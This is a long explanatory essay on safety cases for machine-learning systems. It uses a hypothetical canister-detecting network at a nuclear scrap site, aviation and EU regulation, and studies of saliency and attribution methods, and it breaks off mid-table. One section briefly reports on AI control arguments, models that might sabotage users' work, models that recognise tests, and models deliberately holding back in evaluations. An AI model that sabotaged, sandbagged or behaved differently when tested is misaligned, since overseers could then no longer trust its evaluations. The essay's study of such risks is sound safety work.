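A hypothetical nuclear site crushes lightly contaminated scrap from old buildings. Some of the scrap contains sealed gas canisters, which could burst in the compactor and scatter contaminated dust. A camera photographs each item on a conveyor, and a deep network predicts whether the item contains a canister. If the network detects none, the item goes to the compactor. If it detects one or abstains, staff open the item by hand. The line handles 200,000 items a year, of which about 400 contain a canister.

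The top claim could be that this version of the network, with this camera and these staff, can sort scrap from three named buildings with no more than one burst every ten years on average. That is better than claiming "the network is safe", which nobody could test.

The engineers then look for ways a canister could reach the compactor and burst:

- The network classifies a canister as ordinary scrap.
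- A canister lies under another item, out of the camera's view.
- The network abstains, but a tired member of staff overlooks the canister.
- A dirty lens or a failed lamp spoils every photograph.

A better network would not help with the hidden canister, so the site adds a vibrating table that spreads the scrap into a single layer.

To set the threshold for misses, the engineers work back from the tolerable number of bursts. The compactor has a backup with no learned parts. It presses slowly at first and stops if the resistance rises as it would for a sealed canister. If the backup fails for at most 5% of the canisters that reach it, the line may let through at most:

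1 burst / (4,000 canisters in ten years × 0.05) = 0.005

This is one canister in 200. To support the 5% figure, the engineers collect 59 canisters that the network missed in trials, many of them dented or filthy, and the press stops for all of them. That is just enough for 95% confidence by the rule of three.

To test the threshold itself, staff put 2,000 canisters through the whole line, including hand sorting, with the compactor switched off. Three get through, which gives an upper limit of 0.39%, below the permitted 0.5%. But each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both are right could be as low as 90%. For 95% confidence in both, the site can calculate each limit at 97.5%. The 2,000 canisters are still enough, but the press then has to stop for 72 canisters in a row.

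The network's answer rate needs a minimum too. Staff can open about 20,000 items a year, so if the network abstains on more than about 10% of the scrap, they will have to hurry, and the test results will no longer apply to their work.

All these results depend on the claim that the photographs and test canisters resemble what the line will handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a detailed operational design domain supports such a claim. The domain lists each condition that matters to the network, with its range and how often each value occurs, and the developers check the dataset against the list. For the canister network, the list would include lighting, dirt, the type of canister and the way it lies on the belt. A dataset could contain every type of canister but too few dirty ones.

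The last claim is that the site will notice if performance declines. To check for this, staff put 20 harmless dummy canisters on the belt each week, because real canisters are so rare among the cleared items that opening a random sample would reveal almost nothing. If a dirty lens raised the miss rate to 10%, the system would have an 88% chance of missing at least one dummy in the first week.

### Recording the missing explanation

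The tests used only types of canister that the staff knew. The site would also like to claim that the network will recognise new types because it responds to the shape of a sealed cylinder, but it might instead respond to the red labels that most suppliers use. A faithful explanation could help determine which, but the site does not have one.

The authors should therefore leave that claim out of the argument and record the gap where a reviewer will see it:

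| Entry | What the site records |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | A reliable account of the features by which the network recognises canisters |
| Claim it would support | Results for known types of canister also hold for new types |
| Compensation | Accept scrap only from three buildings with records of their canisters; send unfamiliar items to staff; keep the slow press in service |
| Remaining risk | The network and its monitor both accept a new type as ordinary scrap, and only the press can stop it |
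| Review date | 30 June 2027 |
| Reasons for an earlier review | An unlisted type of canister; two missed dummies in a week; a change to the camera, lamps or network; an explanation method that passes agreed tests |
| If nobody completes the review | Staff sort all scrap by hand |

A measure can compensate for a gap in the evidence only if it addresses that gap. Another 10,000 tests with known types of canister would lower the upper limit on the miss rate for those types but provide no evidence about new ones. Accepting scrap only from buildings with good records would help, because new types would be less likely to arrive.

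The triggers also need to be calculated so that false alarms stay rare. At the permitted miss rate of 0.5%, the network will miss two dummies in the same week about once in four years, while at a miss rate of 10% it will do so in about 61% of weeks.

The final entry is probably the most important, because a review date has little effect if the system can keep running after everyone has forgotten the date. The reviewers should also be prepared to find that the network does rely on red labels, which a good explanation might reveal. The site would then have to restrict the system further.

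### EASA's rule for black boxes

EASA included a rule for this kind of gap in Issue 2 of its concept paper (2024), which sets out what the agency expects from applicants but is not binding law. The rule is based on the expectation that "the 'AI black box' may not always be opened to a sufficient extent".

The paper has one set of objectives for explainability and another for "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition of the latter, which is roughly the planned work that shows developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data. If an applicant cannot fully meet these two sets of objectives, some residual risk remains. The applicant then has to decide whether to add a further layer of protection, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation. The decision depends on:

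- how far the applicant has met the explainability objectives
- how far it has met the learning assurance objectives
- any relevant experience of the system in service
- how much authority the AI has
- how critical its function is

The more authority a system has and the more critical its function, the more likely it is to need the extra layer, whose strength should match the remaining risk. EASA gives no figure for how much of the explainability work an applicant may leave undone, so two applicants with the same evidence could reach different conclusions. The regulator will have to settle such cases one at a time.

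EASA names two protections that can count. The applicant can monitor the network's output and, if something goes wrong, disable the AI and recover through a traditional backup. Where relevant, the applicant can also let users switch the function off so that wrong outputs do not distract them. The safety assessment has to cover these protections and may require them to be independent of the network. The slow press in the canister example would easily count, because it measures resistance and does not use photographs.

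Under EASA's rule, the extra layer may compensate only for shortfalls in explainability and learning assurance, not for an incomplete safety assessment, weak information security or missing work on ethics. If the site followed this rule, it could use the press to compensate for not knowing which features the network uses, but not for failing to look for hazards such as the hidden canister. This limit seems right, because engineers can design a backup only for dangers that somebody has identified.

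The rule is less convincing on the purpose of mitigation, which EASA says is to make unintended or unexplainable outputs less likely. A backup acts after the network has produced its output, so it makes a bad output less harmful but no less likely and no easier to explain. A safety case should therefore describe the gap as compensated for but still open.

### From guidance to European rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposed them in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the rules cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and EASA expects to extend them later to reinforcement learning and generative models.

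The main change is in legal status, because an applicant can treat a concept paper as advice but would have to comply with a rule. The general approach is much the same. In comments to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists explainability and safety risk mitigation among the elements of the new framework, which would keep EASA's existing limits on criticality and on learning in operation. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records, which would make it harder to treat a safety case as finished on the day of approval.

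The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep networks, however good their backups. The argument is strong for an alert that a crew must act on within seconds, without time to check it, but weaker for a maintenance tool whose results an inspector can verify the next morning.

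The proposal is still general. Bailey reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) that a second consultation, planned for 2026, would apply it to the regulations of each area of aviation.

Draft Issue 3 of the concept paper, which EASA opened for comments until 12 August 2026, may change the role of mitigation. The 2024 paper tied mitigation to incomplete explainability and learning assurance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary by the blogger mefby, describes mitigation as a way to manage advanced automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. The summary also reports a proposed credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The credit would reward useful systems, but it would also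 use a forecast of a network's benefits to justify checking it less. If the forecast were wrong, the network would have received too little scrutiny for the risk it posed.

### Nuclear regulators, York and the FAA

British nuclear regulators judge computer-based safety systems with a "two-legged" approach. One leg, production excellence, is evidence that the makers followed good standards, controlled quality and tested thoroughly. The other leg consists of independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the production team check the finished system and assess its testing. If the first leg has weaknesses, the makers must add measures to compensate.

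ONR's 2021 study found that the regulator's principles were strong but that the guidance beneath them would need interpretation for machine learning. The study generally assumed that a system stops learning before it enters service. Even for such a system, production excellence is hard to show if it uses a deep network, because the standards are immature and nobody can review the weights line by line, so the independent leg has to provide more of the confidence. At the scrap site, an outside team could collect its own canisters, photograph them under its own lamps and repeat the tests without telling the developers which types it had chosen.

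AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is closer to a set of instructions for writing the case. It has six stages:

1. Define the scope, starting from the system's hazards and the role of the learned component.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Justify the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
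4. Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
5. Verify the model with data that the developers did not use to build it.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once it is part of the whole system.

Each stage of AMLAS produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, so a reviewer can trace a requirement from a hazard to a set of photographs. AMLAS has no separate stage for explanations, but an author could add an explanation to the fourth or fifth stage if tests of the explanation method showed that it deserved any weight.

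The FAA puts more emphasis on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that it has described to industry. It expects applicants to set requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them:

| Characteristic | Meaning | In the canister example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Share of photographs classified correctly |
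| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Answers for scrap from the three buildings, and for anything else |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Estimated miss rate of 0.15% |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.39% |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Effect of a dimmer lamp on the network's score |
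| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Photographs of every listed type in every permitted condition |

"Precision" and "sensitivity" mean different things here than in medical screening. Applicants can assess all six without explaining any decisions. This is consistent with a principle in the FAA's plan for AI safety that people should be able to understand or oversee an AI's decisions, so oversight can be enough.

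The canister case needs evidence from both the York and FAA approaches because they have opposite weaknesses. A team can follow all six stages of AMLAS carefully and still produce a network that misses too many canisters. A network can score well on the FAA's characteristics because somebody chose easy test cases, but a record of how the developers collected the data might reveal this.

A report from the FAA's technical centre applies a third structure to a neural network that helps to align an aircraft with the runway. It uses "overarching properties", which NASA and FAA researchers developed as an alternative to detailed process rules. These properties require that the developers have defined the right behaviour, that the system carries it out correctly, and that anything in the system beyond what that behaviour requires is harmless. The last property is the hardest to show for a network,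 because nobody can identify which weights are unnecessary. According to the report, its arguments are a strong foundation but need more work before engineers can use them across different levels of criticality and autonomy.

### The unfinished joint standard

An aircraft maker would prefer one safety case that both EASA and the FAA accept. The planned basis is a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee drew on AMLAS, among other methods.

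According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, the first version of the standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Developers may not use this version for functions above design assurance level C. It also leaves out information security and human factors, so an applicant would need other grounds for claiming that a pilot will notice a wrong answer.

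The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first American ballot, which closed in April 2025. It aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In early December 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to use the standard without them.

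According to The Air Current's glossary, an industry standard can serve as a means of compliance if the regulator accepts it, so publication alone will not make the standard sufficient for approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants the standard to reflect experience from a wide range of real projects. The FAA worries that it focuses on the development process and gives too little attention to the deployed model.

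### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does not use the term "safety case", but its requirements for high-risk systems cover much of the same evidence:

- Transparency: people who use the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy, its limits and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm.
- Oversight: the people in charge must be able to understand its limitations, guard against trusting it too much, override it and stop it.
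- Accuracy: the system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose throughout its life. The Act sets no percentage.
- Monitoring: the system must keep logs, and the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance after sale and report serious incidents.

None of this requires a faithful account of how a network produced each output. An instruction such as "this system misses up to 0.4% of canisters and has not been tested on scrap from other buildings" would help users interpret the system's output. For some decisions about individuals, such as the refusal of a loan, the Act also lets the person affected ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This explanation need not describe the network's internal reasoning.

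The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Duties for the high-risk uses it lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both backed later dates.

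Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which is why EASA drafted its proposal. EASA says that the Act and the aviation rules must be applied coherently.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

The canister case depends on a short list of hazards and a known mix of scrap. A general-purpose language model has neither, so its developers need other arguments. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed several in 2024. Three of them depend on explanations to very different degrees:

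- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Testers can support this by trying hard to draw out dangerous abilities, without explaining anything.
- Control: the safeguards around the model would prevent a catastrophe even if it tried to cause one. Testers can have a team, or another model, play the part of a hostile system and attack the safeguards.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but would not. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for this if the model can recognise tests, so explanations of its internal workings would be especially valuable.

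As models become more capable, developers can no longer use the argument from inability. They then have to rely on control, which doesn't require explaining the model's decisions but needs safeguards at least as strong as the model, or on trustworthiness, for which the evidence is weakest.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates such a case. It considers whether the model might sabotage the work of organisations that use it, and concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with the overall conclusion but warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened some of the evidence. Publishing the argument lets a reviewer object to one part without rejecting the rest.

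The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models includes something similar. Developers who sign the code must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions serve the same purpose as the site's reasons for an earlier review. The code is voluntary, but the Commission gained powers in August 2026 to enforce the legal duties behind it.

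### Whether safety cases encourage confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. The people writing a safety case set out to show that the system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful results favorably. A hazard analysis instead starts from the question of how the system could cause harm.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work became a paperwork exercise. They presented it as complete without telling the customer that about 40% of the hazards were still open and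 another 30% were unclassified.

The Nimrod case is strong evidence that a safety case can make people less careful, but it does not show that they would have done better without one, since a checklist can also become a paperwork exercise. It also suggests that recording a gap is useless if the people who accept the risk never see it. For the canister network, the entry about the missing explanation belongs on the page that the site's managers sign.

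Authors can also reduce the bias by listing reasons each claim might be false and looking for evidence of them. A separate team can build the case against the system, provided its pay and promotion do not depend on the system being approved. Both methods can still fail, because the critics may overlook the same problems as the authors.

### When the evidence shares an assumption

The parts of a case can also fail together. Suppose demolition workers wrap 2% of the canisters in plastic sheeting and nobody who wrote the case knows this. The training photographs, the 2,000 test canisters and the weekly dummies all show bare metal. The network mistakes every wrapped canister for ordinary scrap, so eight a year reach the press. If the press fails to stop for 5% of them, they cause about four bursts in ten years, but the site tolerates only one in that time.

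The staff reported every test result correctly, but the top claim is false. Two-legged arguments have the same weakness if the independent team borrows the developers' canisters. The problem may be worse in safety cases for language models, since tests of a model's abilities and tests of its intentions can both depend on the assumption that it isn't deliberately holding back.

One remedy is to list the assumptions behind each claim and look hardest at those that several claims share, though authors can list only the assumptions that have occurred to them. "Canisters arrive unwrapped" would appear under data, testing and monitoring, so it is worth asking the demolition workers whether it is true.

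It therefore helps if some evidence depends on different assumptions. The press responds to resistance, which the sheeting barely affects. If the safety case were correct, the press would stop for a canister no more than about 1.6 times a year on average, but with the wrapped canisters it stops about eight times. The site could also hold its review early if the press stops for a fifth time within a year. This rule would cause a false alarm in about one year in 40 and would have about a 90% chance of revealing the wrapped canisters in the first year, even though nobody had thought of plastic sheeting.

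## What makes an explanation method adequate, with results for image and medical classifiers

In the invented safety case for the scrap site, one reason to hold an early review would be that an explanation method had passed agreed tests. The site would still have to agree on those tests, and the right ones depend on how people want to use the explanations. A method can be good enough to help developers look for faults but far too unreliable to replace any test that uses real canisters.

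### Adequate for which use

Developers can tolerate many misleading explanations because they check each suspicion before acting on it and lose only an afternoon if it is wrong. An operator deciding about one patient usually can't check, so a misleading explanation may lead straight to a wrong decision. An accident investigator needs a faithful explanation of a single output but has months to test it. An explanation method must meet the highest standard when it replaces part of the test evidence in a safety case, because a flaw it misses may then reach patients or passengers.

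Five properties matter, to different degrees for each use:

- Faithfulness: the explanation describes what actually produced the output.
- Completeness: it includes everything that mattered much. A heat map that correctly highlights a tumour but omits the hospital's label, which also swayed the network, fails here.
- Stability: repeated runs and trivial changes to the input give much the same explanation, unless the network's behaviour has changed too.
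- Known error rates: somebody has measured how often the method misses a flaw and how often it raises a false alarm.
- Benefit: people do their task better with the explanation than without it.

| Use | What matters most | A suitable test of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | It leads to real faults that developers would otherwise miss | Count confirmed faults per week of work, with and without it |
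| Helping an operator | Benefit, above all when the system is wrong | Randomly give some operators explanations and compare decisions |
| Investigating an accident | Faithfulness to one output | Change the factor that the explanation names and run the network again |
| Replacing some test evidence | Known error rates | Blind trials on networks with and without known flaws |

### An explanation method as a diagnostic test

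Doctors judge a diagnostic test by how often it detects the disease and how often it alarms healthy people. Safety assessors can judge an explanation method the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of networks submitted for approval have a serious flaw, and that a method reveals 80% of these flaws but also raises a false alarm for 10% of sound networks. For 1,000 networks:

| | Serious flaw | No serious flaw |
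|---|---|---|
| Method raises a concern | 160 | 80 |
| Clean result | 40 | 720 |

Of the 760 networks with a clean result, 40 have a flaw, so a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 5%. A third of the concerns are false, but developers can investigate each concern.

The 80% detection rate probably comes from flaws that researchers planted so they would know which networks were flawed. Natural flaws may be subtler. If the method finds only 40% of them, 120 of the 840 networks with a clean result are flawed, or about 14%.

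Conservative Bayesian inference shows how much testing this difference is worth. Take the earlier example, in which the assessor wants 95% confidence that a network fails at most once in 10,000 times, and assume that a sound network fails at most once in 100,000:

| Evidence from explanations | Confidence that the network is sound | Clean tests still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | about 17,300 |
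| Clean result, method finds 80% of flaws | 95% | about 600 |
| Clean result, method finds 40% of flaws | 86% | about 12,800 |

A good method could therefore greatly reduce the testing needed. But an assessor who assumed the 80% rate when the true rate was 40% would stop more than 12,000 tests too early.

### Heat maps that ignore the network

A heat map can be faithful to a network only if it depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This removes what the network learned, so its heat map for the same image should look quite different. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new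 images, so its heat maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

| Method | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How sensitive the score is to each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | How sensitive the score is to the last layer of image features | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values removed on the way back through the network | Failed |
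| Guided GradCAM | The product of the previous two | Failed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Sensitivity, multiplied by the input or its distance from a baseline | Mixed |

With guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. The methods with mixed results are more worrying in practice. The signs of their values changed almost at once, which a numerical comparison revealed, but the outline of the bird remained visible. These methods multiply by the input, so its shape appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

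A method can pass the tests without explaining anything. A program that used the weights only to generate a random pattern would pass easily, because its pattern would change with the weights.

Failing the sanity checks may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 critique, found that the results depend on the task. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both highlighted the right object and passed the checks. One likely reason for the difference is that almost any map will highlight the object in a picture that contains only one.

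Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that produces its own maps, and reports that the maps changed a lot when the researchers randomised the classifier's layers. It says this suggests that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

### Planted shortcuts

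A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to test whether explanations would reveal them. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates bone age. For one network, they added a hospital tag to every training X-ray of a child before puberty. For others, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

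They tested whether each network relied on a shortcut. A network counted as relying on one if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the network's answers to the expected class. A network counted as normal if no shortcut did this for more than 10% of its answers.

The researchers then compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, scores between 0.5 and 0.7 are moderate and those above 0.75 are high. These are the scores for hand X-rays with a tag:

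| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (an average over noisy copies of the image) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag only somewhat less when the network did not rely on it than when it did, so a developer who saw a bright tag could not tell whether the network was using it. Guided backpropagation, which failed the 2018 tests, was the best at finding the tag but also the most prone to false alarms.

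The other question was whether a developer unaware of the tag would notice a problem from untagged X-rays. For three of the four methods, the maps from the two kinds of network were only weakly similar, at 0.35 to 0.39, so the shortcut did have some effect on the maps. But the developer has no network trained without the shortcut for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the methods performed poorly even on images that contained it.

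Concept methods measure how strongly a network's output depends on a concept, which the developer defines by supplying examples, such as images with a tag. Adebayo and colleagues tried one such method, TCAV, which detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than heat maps but missed the blur. TCAV can test only for concepts that somebody thinks to supply.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only its predictions gave the shortcut network a median of 4. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, every kind of explanation lowered the median to 3, which indicates slight doubt, well short of rejection. People who saw influential training examples also gave the normal network a median of 3. Only people who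 had been warned and also saw TCAV explanations gave the shortcut network a median of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing every type of method on that task. The dispute is partly about how to measure success. The useful measure for a safety case would be how often developers correctly reject a flawed network they know nothing about, and the 200-person study's results on that measure are discouraging.

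### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Natural shortcuts in medicine can closely resemble the planted tag. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, so guessing from the institution alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.82 at a third. Another network could tell the institutions apart almost perfectly from the images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar case of a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

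Explanations did help in a later case, when Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee studied networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately but did much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps often highlighted the letters that radiographers place near the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. This is good evidence that explanations can expose a natural shortcut, at least when researchers suspect one and know what an X-ray should look like.

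In both chest X-ray cases, testing at another hospital revealed the drop in accuracy without using any explanation method. The heat maps helped show why accuracy fell, so developers can see what to fix. A hospital that only wants to know whether to buy the network would learn more from the external test than from the heat maps.

### Why zero importance can mislead

Attribution methods often give each feature a number, and users tend to read zero as "this feature had no effect". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this reading is unsafe for SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods. Both are "complete" in a narrower sense than the one above, meaning that their numbers add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for a baseline. They are also "linear", meaning that if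 a network just adds up separate effects, each feature's number depends only on its own effect.

A hypothetical network that estimates a patient's risk from temperature alone shows the problem. Its estimate rises steadily from 10% at the baseline of 37°C to 40% at 38°C, then falls steadily back to 10% at 39°C. For a patient at 39°C, the attribution must equal the estimate at 39°C minus the estimate at the baseline, which is zero. Yet if the patient's temperature fell by half a degree, the estimate would rise to 25%. A network that ignores temperature and always outputs 10% also gets an attribution of zero.

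The theorem extends this to networks with many features. Suppose that a user wants to know whether a feature affects the output near a particular input, and wants error rates that hold for every network of a reasonably flexible type. Then, for any rule based on these attributions:

guaranteed detection rate ≤ false alarm rate

Using the attribution to find flawed networks works no better than guessing, because detecting 80% of them would mean accepting false alarms for at least 80% of the sound ones. At that minimum rate, 40 flawed and 160 sound networks among the 1,000 above would get a clean result, so the chance of a flaw would still be 20%. The proof leaves the network's behaviour near the input unchanged and alters it further away until the attribution takes whatever value the researchers choose.

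This is a worst-case result, and explanation methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising a single feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the researchers tested single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

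Their alternative is to test the network directly. To find out whether a ten-pixel watermark affects an output, a tester can change those pixels many times and check whether the output changes. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The scrap site could test its worry about red labels in a similar way. Staff could paint over the labels on 50 canisters and photograph them again. If the network then missed many more canisters, staff would know that it had relied on the labels, without needing an explanation method.

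But someone has to suspect the labels first. Direct tests work well for suspected shortcuts, so explanations would add most when nobody suspects one. In the planted-shortcut experiments, explanations were weakest in that situation.

### When retraining changes the explanation

A more recent result concerns stability. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly related. (Here "complete" means that the ranking puts every feature in order, without ties.) The core of the proof is short:

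1. When two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce two equally good models, one relying mainly on the first feature and the other on the second.
2. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model.
3. A stable ranking must give the same order for both.
4. A complete ranking cannot avoid the conflict by calling it a tie.

The researchers also checked the proof by computer. Their example is a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender retrains the model on the same data with a different random starting point, the "most important" reason for refusing a loan can switch from one to the other. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability. The work mostly concerns models built from decision trees and trained on tables of data. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly related, so image networks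 may well have the same problem, but the survey doesn't establish that.

An explanation that changes after retraining may still be correct, because the new model may rely on something different. But the change means that a safety case cannot reuse one version's explanation for the next. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each feature's importance score over at least 25 models and ranking the averages. This method reversed the order of two features less than 1% of the time and reported interchangeable features as tied. The averages are useful for learning what the data support, but less useful to a hospital that installs one of the 25 models and needs to know what that model does.

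### Clinicians who see the heat map

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help people resist a machine's bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in the study that showed how much a biased AI can mislead clinicians. Each clinician saw nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI answers. Six came with them, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. In the ninth, according to The Hospitalist, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's answers and 231 to see the answers alone.

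| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard AI, heat map | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased AI, heat map | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased AI, heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study doesn't prove that heat maps are useless against a biased model. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than with no AI.

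The heat maps may have failed because clinicians had to infer too much from them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician would have had to notice the highlighted bones, connect them with age and conclude that the model was using age instead of the lungs. An explanation can point to the real cause of an error and still not help the person who sees it. A sentence such as "this answer would change if the patient were 70" might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

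Most other studies of clinicians are weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the heat maps came last, practice could also explain some of that increase.

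In another of the eight, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as easy to understand and trustworthy. These ratings are weak evidence of benefit, because an explanation that makes a wrong answer look trustworthy does harm. In a third, 118 people understood and trusted counterfactual explanations, which show how the input would have to differ to change the answer, more than two other types of explanation. The participants weren't medical experts, so clinicians might respond differently.

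Studies that include only correct advice cannot show whether an explanation method is adequate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations on 121 participants, but only in cases where the AI was right, so any explanation that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked helpful.

A better design compares real explanations with a placebo, as drug trials do. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested an AI that suggests insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled its explanations so that the stated contributions belonged to the wrong features, without telling the doctors. If doctors do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them. Ten cases can reveal only a large difference,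 but the method would be easy to repeat with more.

Average results can also hide groups for whom the explanations are worse. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined an AI that rates surgeons' skill from video and highlights the moments behind its rating. Its highlights for needle handling were less reliable in operations on large prostates than on small ones, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An adequacy test, like a test of the classifier, should therefore report error rates for each group.

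### The York analysis of a medical safety case

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) identifies where explanations could support a medical safety case. Its example is a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, while removing it too late raises the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia.

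| Claim in the safety case | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
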